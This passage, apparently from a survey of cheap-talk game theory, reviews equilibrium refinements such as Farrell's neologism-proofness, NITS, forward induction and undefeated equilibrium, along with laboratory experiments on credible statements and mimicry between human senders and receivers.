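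Their three-type example shows that NITS does not always rule out more equilibria than Farrell's criterion. The types 0, 1/2 and 1 are equally likely, payoffs are quadratic and the bias is below 1/4. Full revelation is an equilibrium because exaggerating would raise the receiver's action by at least 1/2, which is too much for a sender with so small a bias. In a second equilibrium, type 0 reveals itself and the other two types share a message. In a third, babbling, all three types share a message. NITS rejects only babbling. Farrell's criterion rejects both the second and the third, since type 1 can credibly identify itself. It accepts full revelation because the highest type in any group that might prefer to pool would lose by pooling. When types are widely spaced, as here, no type lies just below the cutoff to mimic a true claim, so Farrell's test works well.

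### Why listen only to the lowest type?

Dropping half of an objection just because it rules out every equilibrium would be arbitrary, so treating the lowest type differently needs a separate justification. Chen and colleagues start from the sender's bias. She generally wants to seem higher than she is, so the receiver has little reason to doubt her when she claims to be the lowest type. Reading an unexpected message as coming from type 0 is also a weak restriction, since that reading is the least likely to tempt anyone to send the message.

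Evidence makes the asymmetry clearer. Suppose a sender could prove that her type is no higher than it really is. Chen and colleagues give the example of a committee that wants the public to think it deliberated for longer than it did. Announcing a decision proves an upper limit on the time it spent but not a lower one, because members can sit in the room after they have finished. Proof of this kind lets type 0 identify itself, which destroys the equilibria that fail NITS and leaves the others intact. If a sender could instead prove that her type is no lower than it is, type 1 would do so, then the types just below it, and all the cheap-talk equilibria would unravel into full disclosure. The top types' neologism would need this second kind of proof, which cheap talk does not provide.

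Two further arguments change the game slightly and then shrink the change to zero. In the first, the message is a number that states the type. With small probability the sender is honest and always reports the true number, and with small probability the receiver is naive and takes any number literally. If strategic senders leave some low number unused, only an honest sender can have sent it, so the receiver believes it. The lowest type can then get a low action whenever it wants one. In the second, everyone is strategic, but lying slightly reduces the sender's payoff, and bigger lies reduce it more. If higher types never send lower messages than lower types do (and, in the second game, the receiver never answers a higher message with a lower action), the equilibria of both games converge to cheap-talk equilibria that satisfy NITS.

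The arguments for this selection assume that speakers use bigger words for bigger quantities. Chen and colleagues note that, without requiring this ordering, any cheap-talk equilibrium is the limit of some sequence of equilibria in a version of the honest-and-naive game with finitely many types, messages and actions. For small lying costs, they do not know whether NITS could fail without the ordering. The habit is plausible, but it is an additional assumption about language.

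The condition also needs a lowest type, which in the Crawford–Sobel model is the type that no higher type would want to imitate. In some other games, the corresponding type is at the other end. In a model of begging between related animals, for example, the sender wants to seem needier than it is, so Chen and colleagues apply the condition to the fittest type. Both ends qualify if low types want a somewhat higher action than the receiver does and high types want a somewhat lower one. Chen and colleagues leave such cases to later work, and unlike Farrell's criterion, NITS is not defined for arbitrary finite games.

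The no-incentive-to-separate (NITS) condition does extend to Steven Matthews's well-known bargaining model of veto threats. A proposer wants the outcome 0, the status quo is 1, and a chooser with a privately known favourite outcome talks before the proposer makes an offer. The chooser then accepts the offer or keeps the status quo. The lowest type is the chooser with the weakest veto threat. With uniform types and quadratic payoffs, NITS selects the informative equilibrium whenever there is one, while neologism-proof outcomes often fail to exist. Farrell's existence problem therefore affects this standard application as well as expert advice.

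### Choosing preferences before talking

Antić and Persico (2023), in *Equilibrium selection through forward induction in cheap talk games*, return to the observation that both players prefer the same equilibrium before the sender learns her type. To turn this into an argument for selecting that equilibrium, they add an earlier stage in which each player can give up some payoff to change her own preferences. The receiver and the sender each choose a number, and the difference between the two becomes the bias. Both numbers become public, the sender learns her type, and the usual game follows.

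The added stage lets a player signal which equilibrium she expects. Antić and Persico reject an equilibrium of the whole game if some player could choose a different number after which exactly one equilibrium of the talking stage would leave her better off than the original does, and all the others would leave her worse off. The other player can then infer that she expects the one that benefits her. This inference is called forward induction, which means reading a past choice as evidence of what the chooser plans to do next.

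Suppose the costs lead the players to a bias of 1/5, where the talking stage has a babbling and a two-action equilibrium, and both players expect to babble. The sender's expected loss from the talking stage is 0.123 with babbling and would be 0.101 with two actions. If her number is strictly the best choice for someone who expects babbling, then changing it slightly makes her worse off if babbling follows. She would be better off only if the two-action equilibrium followed, so a receiver who sees the change should expect that equilibrium. With three or more equilibria, the sender may have to change her number by more, so that the change is only just worthwhile if the best equilibrium follows and not worthwhile if any other does.

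The proof needs four assumptions. First, different equilibria must give different payoffs. Second, the best available payoff must vary continuously with the players' numbers. Third, each player must have some choice so bad that even the best equilibrium after it is no improvement. Fourth, arbitrarily close to any choice there must be one that leaves only finitely many equilibria. Crawford and Sobel's example satisfies the third assumption if a player can push the bias beyond 1/4, where babbling is the only equilibrium. Under these assumptions, always playing the equilibrium that both players prefer in advance is consistent with forward induction. If they play any other equilibrium at the bias they have chosen, an arbitrarily small change in the costs produces a game in which forward induction rules it out. Antić and Persico extend the result to an ordinary game with a fixed bias by making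 changes of preference more and more costly and taking the limit.

In the uniform-quadratic example, this argument selects the same equilibrium as NITS but avoids the dispute over mimics, because the player who signals does not yet know her type and so no other types could copy her. This is also its main limitation, since Farrell asked what an informed sender could say to upset an equilibrium. At a bias of 1/20, type 0.45 would still prefer the babbling equilibrium. The argument suits advisers and clients who settle their relationship before any information arrives, and Antić and Persico present it as a complement to NITS for such cases. It is less useful when two people meet with fixed preferences and one already knows the facts, because the choice meant to serve as the signal is then only hypothetical.

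### Ordered messages and gradual adjustment

In *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games*, also a 2024 working paper, Gordon and colleagues keep the original timing and restrict the language instead. Messages have a fixed order from low to high. Higher types never send lower messages, and the receiver never answers a higher message with a lower action. The receiver attributes an unused message to a type on the boundary between the types that send lower messages and those that send higher ones.

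The order alone eliminates no equilibrium outcome. Gordon and colleagues combine it with repeated deletion of weakly dominated strategies, meaning strategies that never do better than some alternative and sometimes do worse. At b = 1/20 with three messages, the process begins like this:

- The highest message comes from an interval that ends at 1, so its average type is at least 0.5 and the receiver should never answer it with less. For the same reason she should never answer the lowest message with more than 0.5.
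- Types below 0.2 then have no reason to send the highest message, and types above 0.7 have no reason to send the lowest.
- The receiver should therefore answer the highest message with at least 0.6 and the lowest with at most 0.35.

Further rounds tighten these limits until only the boundaries 2/15 and 7/15 remain, which give the three-action equilibrium. Babbling does not survive. If all types send the middle message, the receiver must read the lowest message as coming from type 0 and the highest as coming from type 1, and some types would gain by sending one of those instead.

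The general result assumes that only one equilibrium outcome satisfies NITS, which the regularity condition guarantees, and that there are at least as many messages as actions in that equilibrium. Some order of deletion then leaves only this outcome. Gordon and colleagues show that the order doesn't matter under a modified notion of dominance that also takes into account the receiver's replies to messages sent with probability zero. They conjecture the same for ordinary weak dominance but have not proved it.

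Their other result, on learning, is that play converges to the same equilibrium if the players start from any ordered strategies and each repeatedly adopts a best response to what the other did last. Gordon's *Iteratively Stable Cheap Talk* (2011) had used a similar process to test whether an equilibrium recovers from small disturbances. The new result holds however far from the equilibrium the players start, and it determines what happens to the neologism that defeats the three-action equilibrium.

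Suppose types above 34/45 begin to use a new, higher message. The receiver answers it with 0.878 and lowers her reply to the old top message from 0.733 to 0.611, since the highest types no longer send it. Types between 0.694 and 34/45 now prefer the new message and adopt it. The boundary between the old top message and the one below it also falls, from 7/15 to 0.406. By the convergence result, the adjustment continues until it reaches the three-action equilibrium again, with every message shifted up one place. The lowest message falls out of use, and the receiver answers it with 0. The new message no longer distinguishes the highest types, just as "outstanding" no longer distinguishes a candidate when every reference letter uses it.

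This gives a reason to accept the three-action equilibrium without ignoring the top types' claim. The top types can make the claim and gain at first, but once everyone has adjusted, the outcome returns to the three-action equilibrium. The same process leads from babbling or the two-action equilibrium to the three-action one if enough messages are available. It also explains why Farrell's objection does not apply to the selected equilibrium in the ordered game. The types that speak use only the highest messages, so any unused messages are lower and can only suggest a low type. Farrell assumed that an unused phrase is always available for every meaning, including "even higher than that", but here exaggeration has left no unused messages at the top of the scale.

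The conclusion is weaker without the regularity condition. Gordon and colleagues construct an example in which two outcomes satisfy NITS, and which one the players reach depends on where they begin. They also acknowledge that repeatedly deleting weakly dominated strategies predicts behaviour badly in some familiar games, such as the centipede game, where two players take turns deciding whether to end the game or let a shared prize grow. The learning result requires less reasoning from the players, but it assumes that they share the order of the messages from the start and keep to it while the rest of their language changes.

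## Laboratory tests of credible statements, 2000–2024

Theorists disagree about how a receiver will treat a statement she did not expect. Experimenters can observe this directly by paying students to play a cheap-talk game and varying what the sender can say. Early experiments tested the refinements for costly signals. Brandts and Holt (1992) found support for the intuitive criterion, and Banks, Camerer and Porter (1994) found that play moved towards more refined equilibria, but no further than that criterion. Lai and Lim published the first experiment devoted to Farrell's criterion in 2018. The few earlier studies of cheap-talk refinements mostly tested other theories, in games that provided little evidence about Farrell's.

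### Early experiments

Sopher and Zapater (2000) found experimental support for Rabin's stricter concept of a credible message. Blume, DeJong, Kim and Sprinkle (2001) compared several criteria, including Farrell's, but focused on partial common interest, which holds, roughly, when the types fall into groups whose members all want the receiver to know which group they belong to. As Lai and Lim point out, the games could not show how useful Farrell's criterion was. It rejected every equilibrium in some games, and in the others it made the same prediction as Pareto efficiency, so subjects who simply looked for a good joint result would have confirmed it by accident.

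Kawagoe and Takizawa (2005), in *Why Lying Pays*, report experiments closer to Farrell's examples. They ran four sessions at Japanese universities in 1999, using three games in which the sender was equally likely to be type A or type B. The sender could say only "I am type A" or "I am type B". The receiver had one best action for each type and a safe action for when she was unsure. In the first game, both types wanted the receiver to recognise them, and senders told the truth 225 times out of 234.

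The second game has the incentives of "I won't tell you". A sender gets 4 if the receiver takes the safe action, 3 if she identifies the sender's type and 2 if she mistakes it for the other type. Most refinements predict babbling, yet senders told the truth 66 times out of 78. In *Equilibrium refinement vs. level-k analysis* (2008), Kawagoe and Takizawa attributed such results to over-communication, the tendency of subjects in many experiments to reveal more than equilibrium theory predicts. They concluded that level-k models, in which players think only a limited number of steps ahead, explain the data better than refinements do. For example, the simplest senders might tell the truth, while receivers one step up believe them and senders one step further exploit that belief.

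Lai and Lim interpret the second game differently. It had only two messages, and the revealing equilibrium used both, so that equilibrium passes Farrell's test by default. The subjects also had no way to say "I won't tell you". Their honesty is therefore not evidence for or against the criterion.

### Adding "I won't tell you"

Lai and Lim ran the same game with and without the phrase "I won't tell you" at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. They recruited 292 undergraduates, 160 of whom played games with English messages. The computer drew a number between 1 and 100, and the sender was type s if it was above 50 and type t otherwise. All senders could say that the number was above 50 or that it was not, but only some could also say "I won't tell you". The receiver then chose L, C or R. The sender's payoff comes first in each cell.

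| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1, type s | 30, 20 | 20, 30 | 0, 8 |
| Game 1, type t | 30, 20 | 8, 0 | 20, 30 |
| Game 2, type s | 50, 20 | 20, 30 | 0, 8 |
| Game 2, type t | 10, 20 | 8, 0 | 20, 30 |

A receiver who knows nothing does best with L. She prefers C if she thinks the probability of s is at least 2/3, and R if it is at most 5/11. In both games, revelation gives the sender 20 and the receiver 30, while babbling gives the sender 30 on average and the receiver 20. The players therefore prefer different equilibria, and because both equilibria give a total of 50, subjects who care about efficiency have no reason to favour either one.

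Game 1 has the same incentives as the "I won't tell you" example, and Farrell's criterion gives the same result. "I won't tell you" is a credible neologism in the truthful equilibrium because it raises both types' payoffs from 20 to 30, while the babbling equilibrium is neologism-proof.

In the revealing equilibrium of Game 2, the same phrase would raise type s's payoff from 20 to 50 but lower type t's from 20 to 10. The phrase describes both types but only type s would gain by using it, so it is not credible and the equilibrium is neologism-proof. The babbling equilibrium is not neologism-proof, because type t would gain by identifying itself (20 instead of 10) and type s would lose by making the same claim (0 instead of 50). Both types rank the outcomes as they do in the variant of "I can't tell you" in which t2 likes passing for t1 least of all.

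With only two messages, truthful revelation passes in both games by default. Babbling still passes in Game 1 and fails in Game 2.

Each of the four treatments had four groups of five senders and five receivers. Subjects kept their roles for 20 rounds and met a random partner from their group in each round. Before learning the number, senders stated what they would say in either case, and receivers stated how they would answer each message. Lai and Lim counted a round as fully revealing only if the sender told the truth and the receiver chose the matching action.

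| | Game 1, two messages | Game 1, three messages | Game 2, two messages | Game 2, three messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neologism-proof outcomes | Both | Babbling | Revelation | Revelation |
| Full revelation | 66% | 21% | 55% | 39% |
| Type s tells the truth | 85% | 45% | 86% | 38% |
| Type t tells the truth | 85% | 40% | 79% | 61% |
| Type s says "I won't tell you" | – | 45% | – | 58% |
| Type t says "I won't tell you" | – | 45% | – | 31% |
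| Receiver answers "s" with C | 71% | 54% | 62% | 80% |
| Receiver answers "t" with R | 84% | 56% | 70% | 72% |

The credible phrase reduced full revelation from 66% to 21% (p = 0.015). The non-credible phrase reduced it from 55% to 39%, but this drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.2). With three messages available, full revelation was more common in Game 2 than in Game 1 (p = 0.041). All three results are consistent with Farrell's criterion.

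The middle result needs care because Lai and Lim treat each group as one observation, so every comparison sets four numbers against four. An exact test on samples of that size can't give a one-sided p-value below 1/70, or about 0.014. The fall in Game 1 is therefore about as clear as this design can make it, but the test could easily miss a real fall of 16 points. There is better evidence that the phrase did little harm in Game 2 if we ignore the words and count only whether the receiver chose the right action. On that measure, revelation is 55% with two messages and 51% with three. Many senders of type s had stopped stating their type, but the receiver often worked it out.

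### Who stayed silent, and what it earned them

In Game 1 both types used the new phrase equally often, as they should if it is credible. In Game 2 type s used it nearly twice as often as type t. Farrell's theory predicts that only type s will be tempted, but that the temptation will have no effect, because a receiver who realises that only type s stays silent will answer silence with C.

That second step did not happen. Receivers answered "I won't tell you" with L 55% of the time, so a silent sender of type s earned an average of 27.5 from those replies alone, compared with at most 20 from being recognised. The receivers' choice of L was reasonable. Because 31% of type t also stayed silent, a silent sender was type s only about 65% of the time, just short of the 2/3 at which C becomes the better reply. The silent senders of type t gave up a likely 20 for a likely 10 and made type s harder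 to identify.

Receivers also changed how much they trusted plain claims. In Game 2, a sender of type s who wants to hide can now do so without lying, which makes the claim "my type is s" more trustworthy, and the share of receivers acting on it rose from 62% to 80%. In Game 1, trust in both claims fell more than was warranted. Claims to be s were still true about 75% of the time and claims to be t about 80%, often enough that the matching action was the best reply to each.

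Play in Game 1 also did not move to the babbling equilibrium once the phrase had upset revelation. Senders would have earned 30 from babbling, but they averaged 19.48 with three messages, slightly less than the 19.75 they averaged with two. Receivers fell from 24.96 to 19.29, which is less than the 20 they could have secured by always choosing L. Payoffs were low because of miscommunication. Receivers chose R against type s, which pays the sender nothing, in 34% of cases, up from 16%, and chose C against type t in 18%, up from 10%. The payoffs may partly explain these errors, because a receiver who knows nothing expects 19 from R and 20 from L, and so loses little by guessing R, even though that guess leaves a sender of type s with nothing.

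The criterion correctly identified which equilibrium the new phrase would damage, but the equilibrium that the criterion favours did not replace it. Lai and Lim defend the modest levels of full revelation by noting that the measure requires two people to do their part, so if each does so 70% of the time, the joint rate is only 49%. They rightly base their case on the differences between treatments. The data give much stronger support to the claim that credibility makes a difference than to the claim that people play neologism-proof equilibria.

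In games with the same rankings as Game 2, Rabin predicts revelation, while Peeters and Potters predict pooling. With two messages, 58% of the receivers' plans matched the action to the claimed type, and with three, 72% did, which gives some support to Rabin's prediction.

The other dispute concerns Farrell's assumption that some messages stay unused. If senders chose at random among all the messages that lead to the same reply, adding a message should change nothing, but here it changed a good deal. Most senders also settled into a habit. Of those with two messages, 90% kept to one plan in at least eight of the last ten rounds, as did 65% of those with three.

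### Lying aversion and other rivals

Part of this has a simpler explanation, which is that many people dislike lying and "I won't tell you" is not a lie. Sánchez-Pagés and Vorsatz (2009) had already found that senders who tell the truth when they have two messages become less truthful when they can also stay silent. In Lai and Lim's experiment, the share of senders' plans that were truthful for both types fell from 71% to 33% in Game 1 and from 76% to 31% in Game 2. The drop was about the same whether or not the new phrase was credible, as lying aversion predicts but Farrell's criterion does not.

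Lai and Lim answer that lying aversion doesn't explain how receivers behaved, or why the two types used silence equally in one game and unequally in the other. But senders who dislike lying and otherwise follow their payoffs would produce the same pattern of silence without any idea of credibility, because type s stands to get 50 from L in Game 2 and type t only 10. The receivers' behaviour is harder to explain this way, since they trusted plain claims more after the non-credible phrase appeared and less after the credible one did.

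Lai and Lim also asked senders to predict the receiver's action and paid them for correct guesses. In Game 1 with three messages, senders who had said "my type is s" expected the receiver to choose L anyway in 54% of cases, and those who had said "my type is t" expected it in 41%. Senders who expect to be ignored earn the same whatever they say, yet these senders told the truth. Lai and Lim call this a lexicographic preference for truth, one that matters only when payoffs are equal. It fills a gap in Farrell's theory, which doesn't specify which words people will use in an equilibrium.

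They also tried a level-k model of the kind common in this literature. It did not fully explain some of the results from Game 1 with three messages and Game 2 with two, and they regard it as a complement to Farrell's criterion. Announcement-proofness and Rabin's concept do better, making the same predictions as Farrell's criterion in all four treatments. The experiment is therefore evidence for the general idea that credible statements upset equilibria, but it can't show which definition of credibility is best.

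### Symbols and missing words

Lai and Lim used the remaining 132 subjects, who played without a common language, to test the evolutionary interpretation of Farrell's idea. Groups of two senders and two receivers played 40 rounds. Senders could send only "$" or "%" in the first 20 rounds, and could also send "&" from round 21. On that interpretation, receivers first answer the new symbol with L. In Game 1, the symbol should then come to mean "either type" and end any revelation of the sender's type. In Game 2, L attracts only type s, so the symbol should come to mean s and lose its appeal.

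Subjects might also use a new message just because the experimenters had provided it. To check this, Lai and Lim ran Game 1 again with "my type is s" as the third message.

| | Game 1, "&" added | Game 2, "&" added | Game 1, "my type is s" added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 12 | 12 | 9 |
| "$" and "%" acquire distinct meanings | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| Of these, the new message comes to mean "either type" | 3 | 1 | 0 |
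| How often senders use the new message | 47% | 25% | 36% |
| Right action, first 20 rounds | 49% | 53% | 51% |
| Right action, last 20 rounds | 45% | 56% | 56% |

The results in every row are in the direction the theory predicts. In the clearest group of Game 1, "$" always came from type t, and "%" came from type s 87% of the time. Once "&" was available, senders used it in about half of all rounds; type s sent it 55% of the time and type t 45%. Receivers then chose the correct action 55% of the time, down from 70%.

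However, most of the differences are too small to be sure of. Senders used "&" significantly more in Game 1 than in Game 2, but none of the changes in the last two rows is significant. The gap between three groups out of six and one out of nine rests on very few cases; by an exact test, chance would produce a gap at least that large in the predicted direction about one time in seven. Lai and Lim conclude that the theory works without a common language only in selected groups, and they take the contrast with the English treatments as a sign of how much literal meaning matters.

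Farrell has the receiver go straight to judging whether to believe a statement, which is safe only if both players know which statements the sender could have made, even when they share a vocabulary. *Fragile meaning* (Blume, Noussair and Ye, 2024) made it uncertain whether messages with an obvious meaning were available to the sender. Sender and receiver agreed on the best action in every state, and the game still had equilibria in which people use the messages literally. Meaning proved fragile even though these equilibria were the best for both sides. The experiment does not test credibility, because nobody had a reason to lie, but it bears on whether the receiver can tell what a statement means before she decides whether to believe it.

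In *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games*, subjects could write messages in ordinary text. This made outcomes more efficient and benefited senders more than receivers.

### How strongly a credible deviation tempts

Lai and Lim chose games in which Farrell's criterion selects at least one equilibrium. When it rejects every equilibrium, as in the uniform-quadratic example with a bias below 1/2, experimenters have no predicted equilibrium to test. De Groot Ruiz, Offerman and Onderstal (2015), in *Equilibrium selection in experimental cheap talk games*, rank equilibria by stability instead of only accepting or rejecting them. Under their average credible deviation criterion (ACDC), an equilibrium is less stable the more often senders have a credible deviation and the more they would gain from it. ACDC selects the most stable equilibrium.

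A grade can distinguish among the three equilibria at a bias of 1/20, all of which Farrell's criterion rejects. The equilibria differ in how many types are tempted by the highest types' claim and in how strongly they are tempted.

| Receiver's actions | Claim by the highest types | Share of types it tempts | Their average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | "above 0.6" | 40% | 0.120 |
| 0.2 and 0.7 | "above 11/15" | 27% | 0.044 |
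| 1/15, 3/10 and 11/15 | "above 34/45" | 24% | 0.035 |

The full criterion also counts credible claims by lower types, but these figures already show that the highest types have the least reason to make such claims in the equilibrium with the most actions. The no-incentive-to-separate condition also selects this equilibrium.

De Groot Ruiz and colleagues found that ACDC fits the results of several earlier experiments that other researchers had designed to test other ideas. They then ran their own experiment, reported in *For those about to talk we salute you* (2013), in a setting where existing criteria give no guidance. They found that credible deviations matter there and "matter gradually". Lai and Lim report that, in the same study, Farrell's criterion performed well wherever it made a unique prediction, which ACDC shared. Where it did not, the equilibrium that ACDC selects performed best.

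This is probably the most useful result for anyone who wants to keep Farrell's idea but drop his all-or-nothing test. If behavior becomes less stable as the temptation to deviate grows, the absence of any neologism-proof equilibrium means only that the most stable equilibrium available is somewhat unstable. But ACDC, like Farrell's test, still bases credibility on payoffs in the original equilibrium, so it rates babbling in "I can't tell you" as less stable because of a claim that t2 would go on to copy.

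### "I can't tell you" in the laboratory

The main empirical question that Farrell's critics raise is whether the copying would happen, and this can't be tested with Lai and Lim's games. In their Game 2, type t has a credible claim against babbling, but revelation is an equilibrium too, so no one has a reason to undermine the claim once it is established. Kawagoe and Takizawa's third game is different.

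| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 4, 4 | 1, 1 | 2, 3 |
| Type B | 3, 1 | 2, 4 | 4, 3 |

X is the receiver's best action against type A, Y is her best action against type B, and Z is the safe action. Subtracting 2 from each of the sender's payoffs and 1 from each of the receiver's turns this table into Farrell's. Subtracting these constants doesn't change either player's incentives, so the game is "I can't tell you", with A as t1 and B as t2. Babbling is its only equilibrium outcome, and "I am type A" is credible against it. Kawagoe and Takizawa list babbling in their main text as the prediction of almost all refinements, but they confirm in their appendix that no equilibrium of the game is neologism-proof.

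They devoted half of their last two sessions to this game, with 13 subjects in each session and 13 rounds. Subjects switched between the roles of sender and receiver and never knew whom they were facing. Type A senders claimed to be A in 64 of 78 cases (82%), and type B senders made the same claim in 54 of 78 (69%). The mimicry that Farrell's comparison leaves out was therefore common. Given how receivers responded, a type B sender got about 3.4 on average from lying and 2.8 from telling the truth.

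With so many impostors, a sender who claimed to be type A was telling the truth only 54% of the time. The receiver should prefer X only if that probability is above 2/3, so she should have chosen the safe action, Z. She did so in 55% of cases, but in 34% she chose X as if the claim were true, which earned her about 2.6 on average when Z would have earned 3 for certain. Across both messages, receivers chose the babbling action in half of all rounds, and Kawagoe and Takizawa found no trend towards it as the session went on.

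Of the 13 subjects whose individual choices survive, only one behaved as the babbling equilibrium requires in both roles. Four usually claimed to be type A regardless of their true type, yet sometimes believed the same claim as receivers. Kawagoe and Takizawa connect this with truth bias, a term McCornack and Parks introduced in 1986 for people's default assumption that others are honest. McCornack and Parks had studied couples watching videotapes of each other. In this experiment, the bias appeared between strangers who saw only one of two fixed sentences and had the payoff table in front of them.

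Its size is less certain than its existence. In the first session, the receiver's actions had the same letters as the types, and 25 of 40 receivers who heard "I am type A" chose the action labelled A. Kawagoe and Takizawa then changed the labels in case the letters were prompting people, and the rate in the last two sessions was the 34% noted above. Subjects in those sessions also played only this game, instead of alternating among three, so practice may account for part of the fall.

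To explain the trust that remained, they adapted a model by Vincent Crawford that is close in spirit to level-k reasoning. Some senders always tell the truth, others always claim to be type A, and sophisticated players take both kinds into account. If a share q of senders is truthful and everyone else claims to be A, the probability that such a claim is true is

1/(2 − q).

This exceeds 2/3 when q is above 1/2. A sophisticated receiver will therefore choose X if she thinks that most senders are honest, even though she knows that a sophisticated sender would lie. The model accounts for the pattern of replies, but the subjects who trusted the claim overestimated how many senders were honest, since only 31% of type B told the truth. They could have noticed this, because the experimenters wrote the true types and the messages on a blackboard after every round. Kawagoe and Takizawa concede that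 they can't explain why such beliefs would last, or why some senders would stay honest when honest senders earn less than the rest.

The experiment has one serious gap as a test of Farrell's criterion. If everyone babbles by saying "I am type B", type A can break away with the unused message "I am type A". But these subjects mostly converged on saying "I am type A", so type A needed a third message to break away, and the experimenters supplied only two. Thirteen rounds are also too few to show whether receivers would eventually ignore any such claim.

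## Criteria that follow a deviation through, 1993–2025

Farrell's criterion assumes that a copier would still get its old payoff by staying silent, so it does not account for the copying that Kawagoe and Takizawa observed in their third game. Several later criteria let that payoff change. Some compare the tested equilibrium only with other complete equilibria, in which the receiver already allows for copiers. Others start with a statement and let the sender and receiver adjust in turn until neither wants to change.

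### Defeated by another equilibrium

George Mailath, Masahiro Okuno-Fujiwara and Andrew Postlewaite proposed undefeated equilibrium in *Belief-based refinements in signalling games*. If the receiver changes her beliefs after an unexpected message, she usually has to change her beliefs after the expected ones too. Once all her beliefs are consistent again, the players are in a different equilibrium. The receiver should therefore treat an unexpected message as a proposal to play some equilibrium in which that message is expected.

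Take a message m that nobody sends in the tested equilibrium, and another equilibrium in which the types in a set K send it. The second equilibrium defeats the first if

- every type in K does at least as well in the second, and at least one does strictly better; and
- in the first, the receiver's belief after m does not fit this reading, under which the types that strictly gain send m for certain, indifferent types in K may send it, and no other type does.

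Gisèle Umbhauer developed a similar idea independently. Perez-Richet's *Interim Bayesian Persuasion* (2013) follows her in dropping the requirement that every type in K be willing, so the receiver attributes m to the members of K that gain, even if others would rather keep the old equilibrium.

In the education model with one low-productivity worker in ten, the definition deals with Stiglitz's objection. The speech that upset the equilibrium without education was "I have 0.15 units of education, so pay me 2". That speech does not count, because no equilibrium pays 2 for so little education when low-productivity workers would acquire that much too. The separating equilibrium, where the two types get 1 and 1.5, fails because both types prefer another equilibrium, in which everyone acquires 0.05 units and earns 1.9.

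The test gives plausible answers in Farrell's examples when some messages are left unused. Revelation defeats babbling in "I will tell you", and the reverse holds in "I won't tell you". In "I can't tell you", every equilibrium gives the sender the same payoffs as babbling, so no equilibrium defeats babbling.

The first condition means that the test rules out fewer equilibria. In the beer–quiche game, the wimp prefers the equilibrium in which both types eat quiche to the one in which both drink beer, so the beer equilibrium cannot defeat the quiche equilibrium, and both equilibria survive. The test also requires an unused message, so in cheap-talk games it depends on Farrell's assumption about such messages as much as his own criterion does.

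Defeat describes a single move from one equilibrium to another. Whether an equilibrium is recurrent in Rabin and Sobel's sense (1996) depends on where a series of such moves leads. The equilibria can be drawn as points, with an arrow from each to those that a deviation might bring about. Babbling is recurrent in "I can't tell you" because the arrows lead back to it. Applying the criterion therefore requires a separate theory of deviations to determine the arrows.

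### Starting from the truth

Sémirat and Forges (2023), in *Forward-neologism-proof equilibrium and better response dynamics*, start with a sender who fully reveals their type, and pool types only as long as some type prefers the reply another type gets to its own. Most refinements instead start with an equilibrium and look for types that want to leave it.

Their setting is a Crawford–Sobel game with finitely many types. The types are ordered, the receiver chooses a number, and each player's payoff is strictly concave with a single peak. Higher types prefer higher actions than lower types do, and the sender always wants a higher action than the receiver does. A pure-strategy equilibrium is then a division of the types into groups that share a message, in which no type prefers the receiver's reply to another group.

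A game with three equally likely types (0, 1/2 and 1), quadratic payoffs and a bias of 0.3 is enough to show the process. The types prefer the actions 0.3, 0.8 and 1.3, respectively.

| Groups | Receiver's replies | Distance from what type 0 wants | Type 1/2 | Type 1 | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each type alone | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | No |
| 0 alone; 1/2 with 1 | 0, 0.75 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.55 | Yes |
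| All together | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | Yes |

When every type tells the truth, type 1/2 prefers the reply to type 1, which is only 0.2 from what it wants. If it switches to type 1's message, the receiver answers the shared message with 0.75 and no type wants to switch again. If type 0 instead moves first and joins type 1/2, the receiver answers that pair with 0.25. Type 1/2 then switches to type 1's message and leaves type 0 alone, so the types end up in the same groups whichever of the two moves first.

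Sémirat and Forges prove that this always happens in their setting, and that every run ends at the same equilibrium division, which they call Π*. They show that Π* is undefeated or, equivalently, forward-neologism-proof, their variant of Farrell's concept. Sémirat (2024), in *Undefeated equilibrium and better response dynamics in sender receiver games*, presents the convergence as a proof that such an equilibrium exists. A later article, *Converging Better Response Dynamics in Sender-Receiver Games*, adds that no equilibrium division has more groups than Π*. If types are uniformly distributed and payoffs are quadratic with a constant bias, then before the sender learns her type, both players prefer Π* to every other equilibrium.

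Farrell's criterion rejects both pure equilibria of the three-type game. It rejects babbling because types 1/2 and 1 can credibly say "my type is 1/2 or 1". The receiver replies 0.75, and only those two types gain. It rejects Π* because type 1 can credibly identify itself and get the reply 1 instead of 0.75, while type 1/2 would not gain by copying it. But once type 1 stops sending the old message, the receiver knows that only type 1/2 sends it and replies 0.5. Type 1/2 then prefers the reply 1 and copies type 1's new message, so the two types pool again. The variant still rejects babbling, since "1/2 or 1" is a message in another equilibrium that both its senders prefer. It no longer rejects Π*, because no equilibrium separates type 1 from type 1/2.

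Both equilibria satisfy the no-incentive-to-separate condition, so it does not help choose between them. By revealing itself, type 0 would get action 0, which is the same action it gets in Π* and worse for it than the 0.5 it gets under babbling.

Sémirat (2025), in *Selecting equilibria in single peaked, single crossing sender-receiver cheap talk games*, states the same idea as a rule about beliefs. A type that deviates begins by pretending to be truthful, other types may imitate it, and the receiver's belief must be one at which this process could end. An equilibrium fails if some type would strictly gain from where it is finally placed, and only one outcome passes. Farrell's criterion, by contrast, stops at the sender's opening statement. However, all these results rely on ordered types and a bias in one direction, and the "I can't tell you" example has neither, since t1 wants to be recognized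 and t2 wants to stay hidden.

*Meaning in Communication Games* (2022) has no such restriction. It represents the players' existing language as the strategy of a receiver who takes messages at face value. Each player then replies to the other, with some limits on which best replies are allowed. An equilibrium that this reasoning leads to is called a language equilibrium, and every sender–receiver game has one.

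In "I can't tell you", a literal-minded receiver would answer "my type is t1" with a(t1) and "I won't tell you" with a(T), so t1 identifies itself and t2 declines to answer. Once the receiver works out that only t2 declines, t2 also claims to be t1, and she responds to that claim with a(T). If she keeps her last reply to messages no longer in use, neither player changes strategy again, and the procedure ends in babbling, with both types saying "my type is t1". Most of Kawagoe and Takizawa's senders also made this claim, whatever their type, a choice of message that a test that only accepts or rejects outcomes could not have predicted.

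### Talk added to costly signals

Two recent theories put the speeches into games that already have costly signals. They differ in what makes a claim worth believing.

For Clark and Fudenberg, credibility depends on which types could have a reason to send the signal. A type is justified in sending it if the receiver has some sensible reply, possibly a random one, that leaves this type at least as well off as in equilibrium and no other type strictly better off. Their condition requires that, after each signal, the receiver reply to at least one message as if she faced only justified types.

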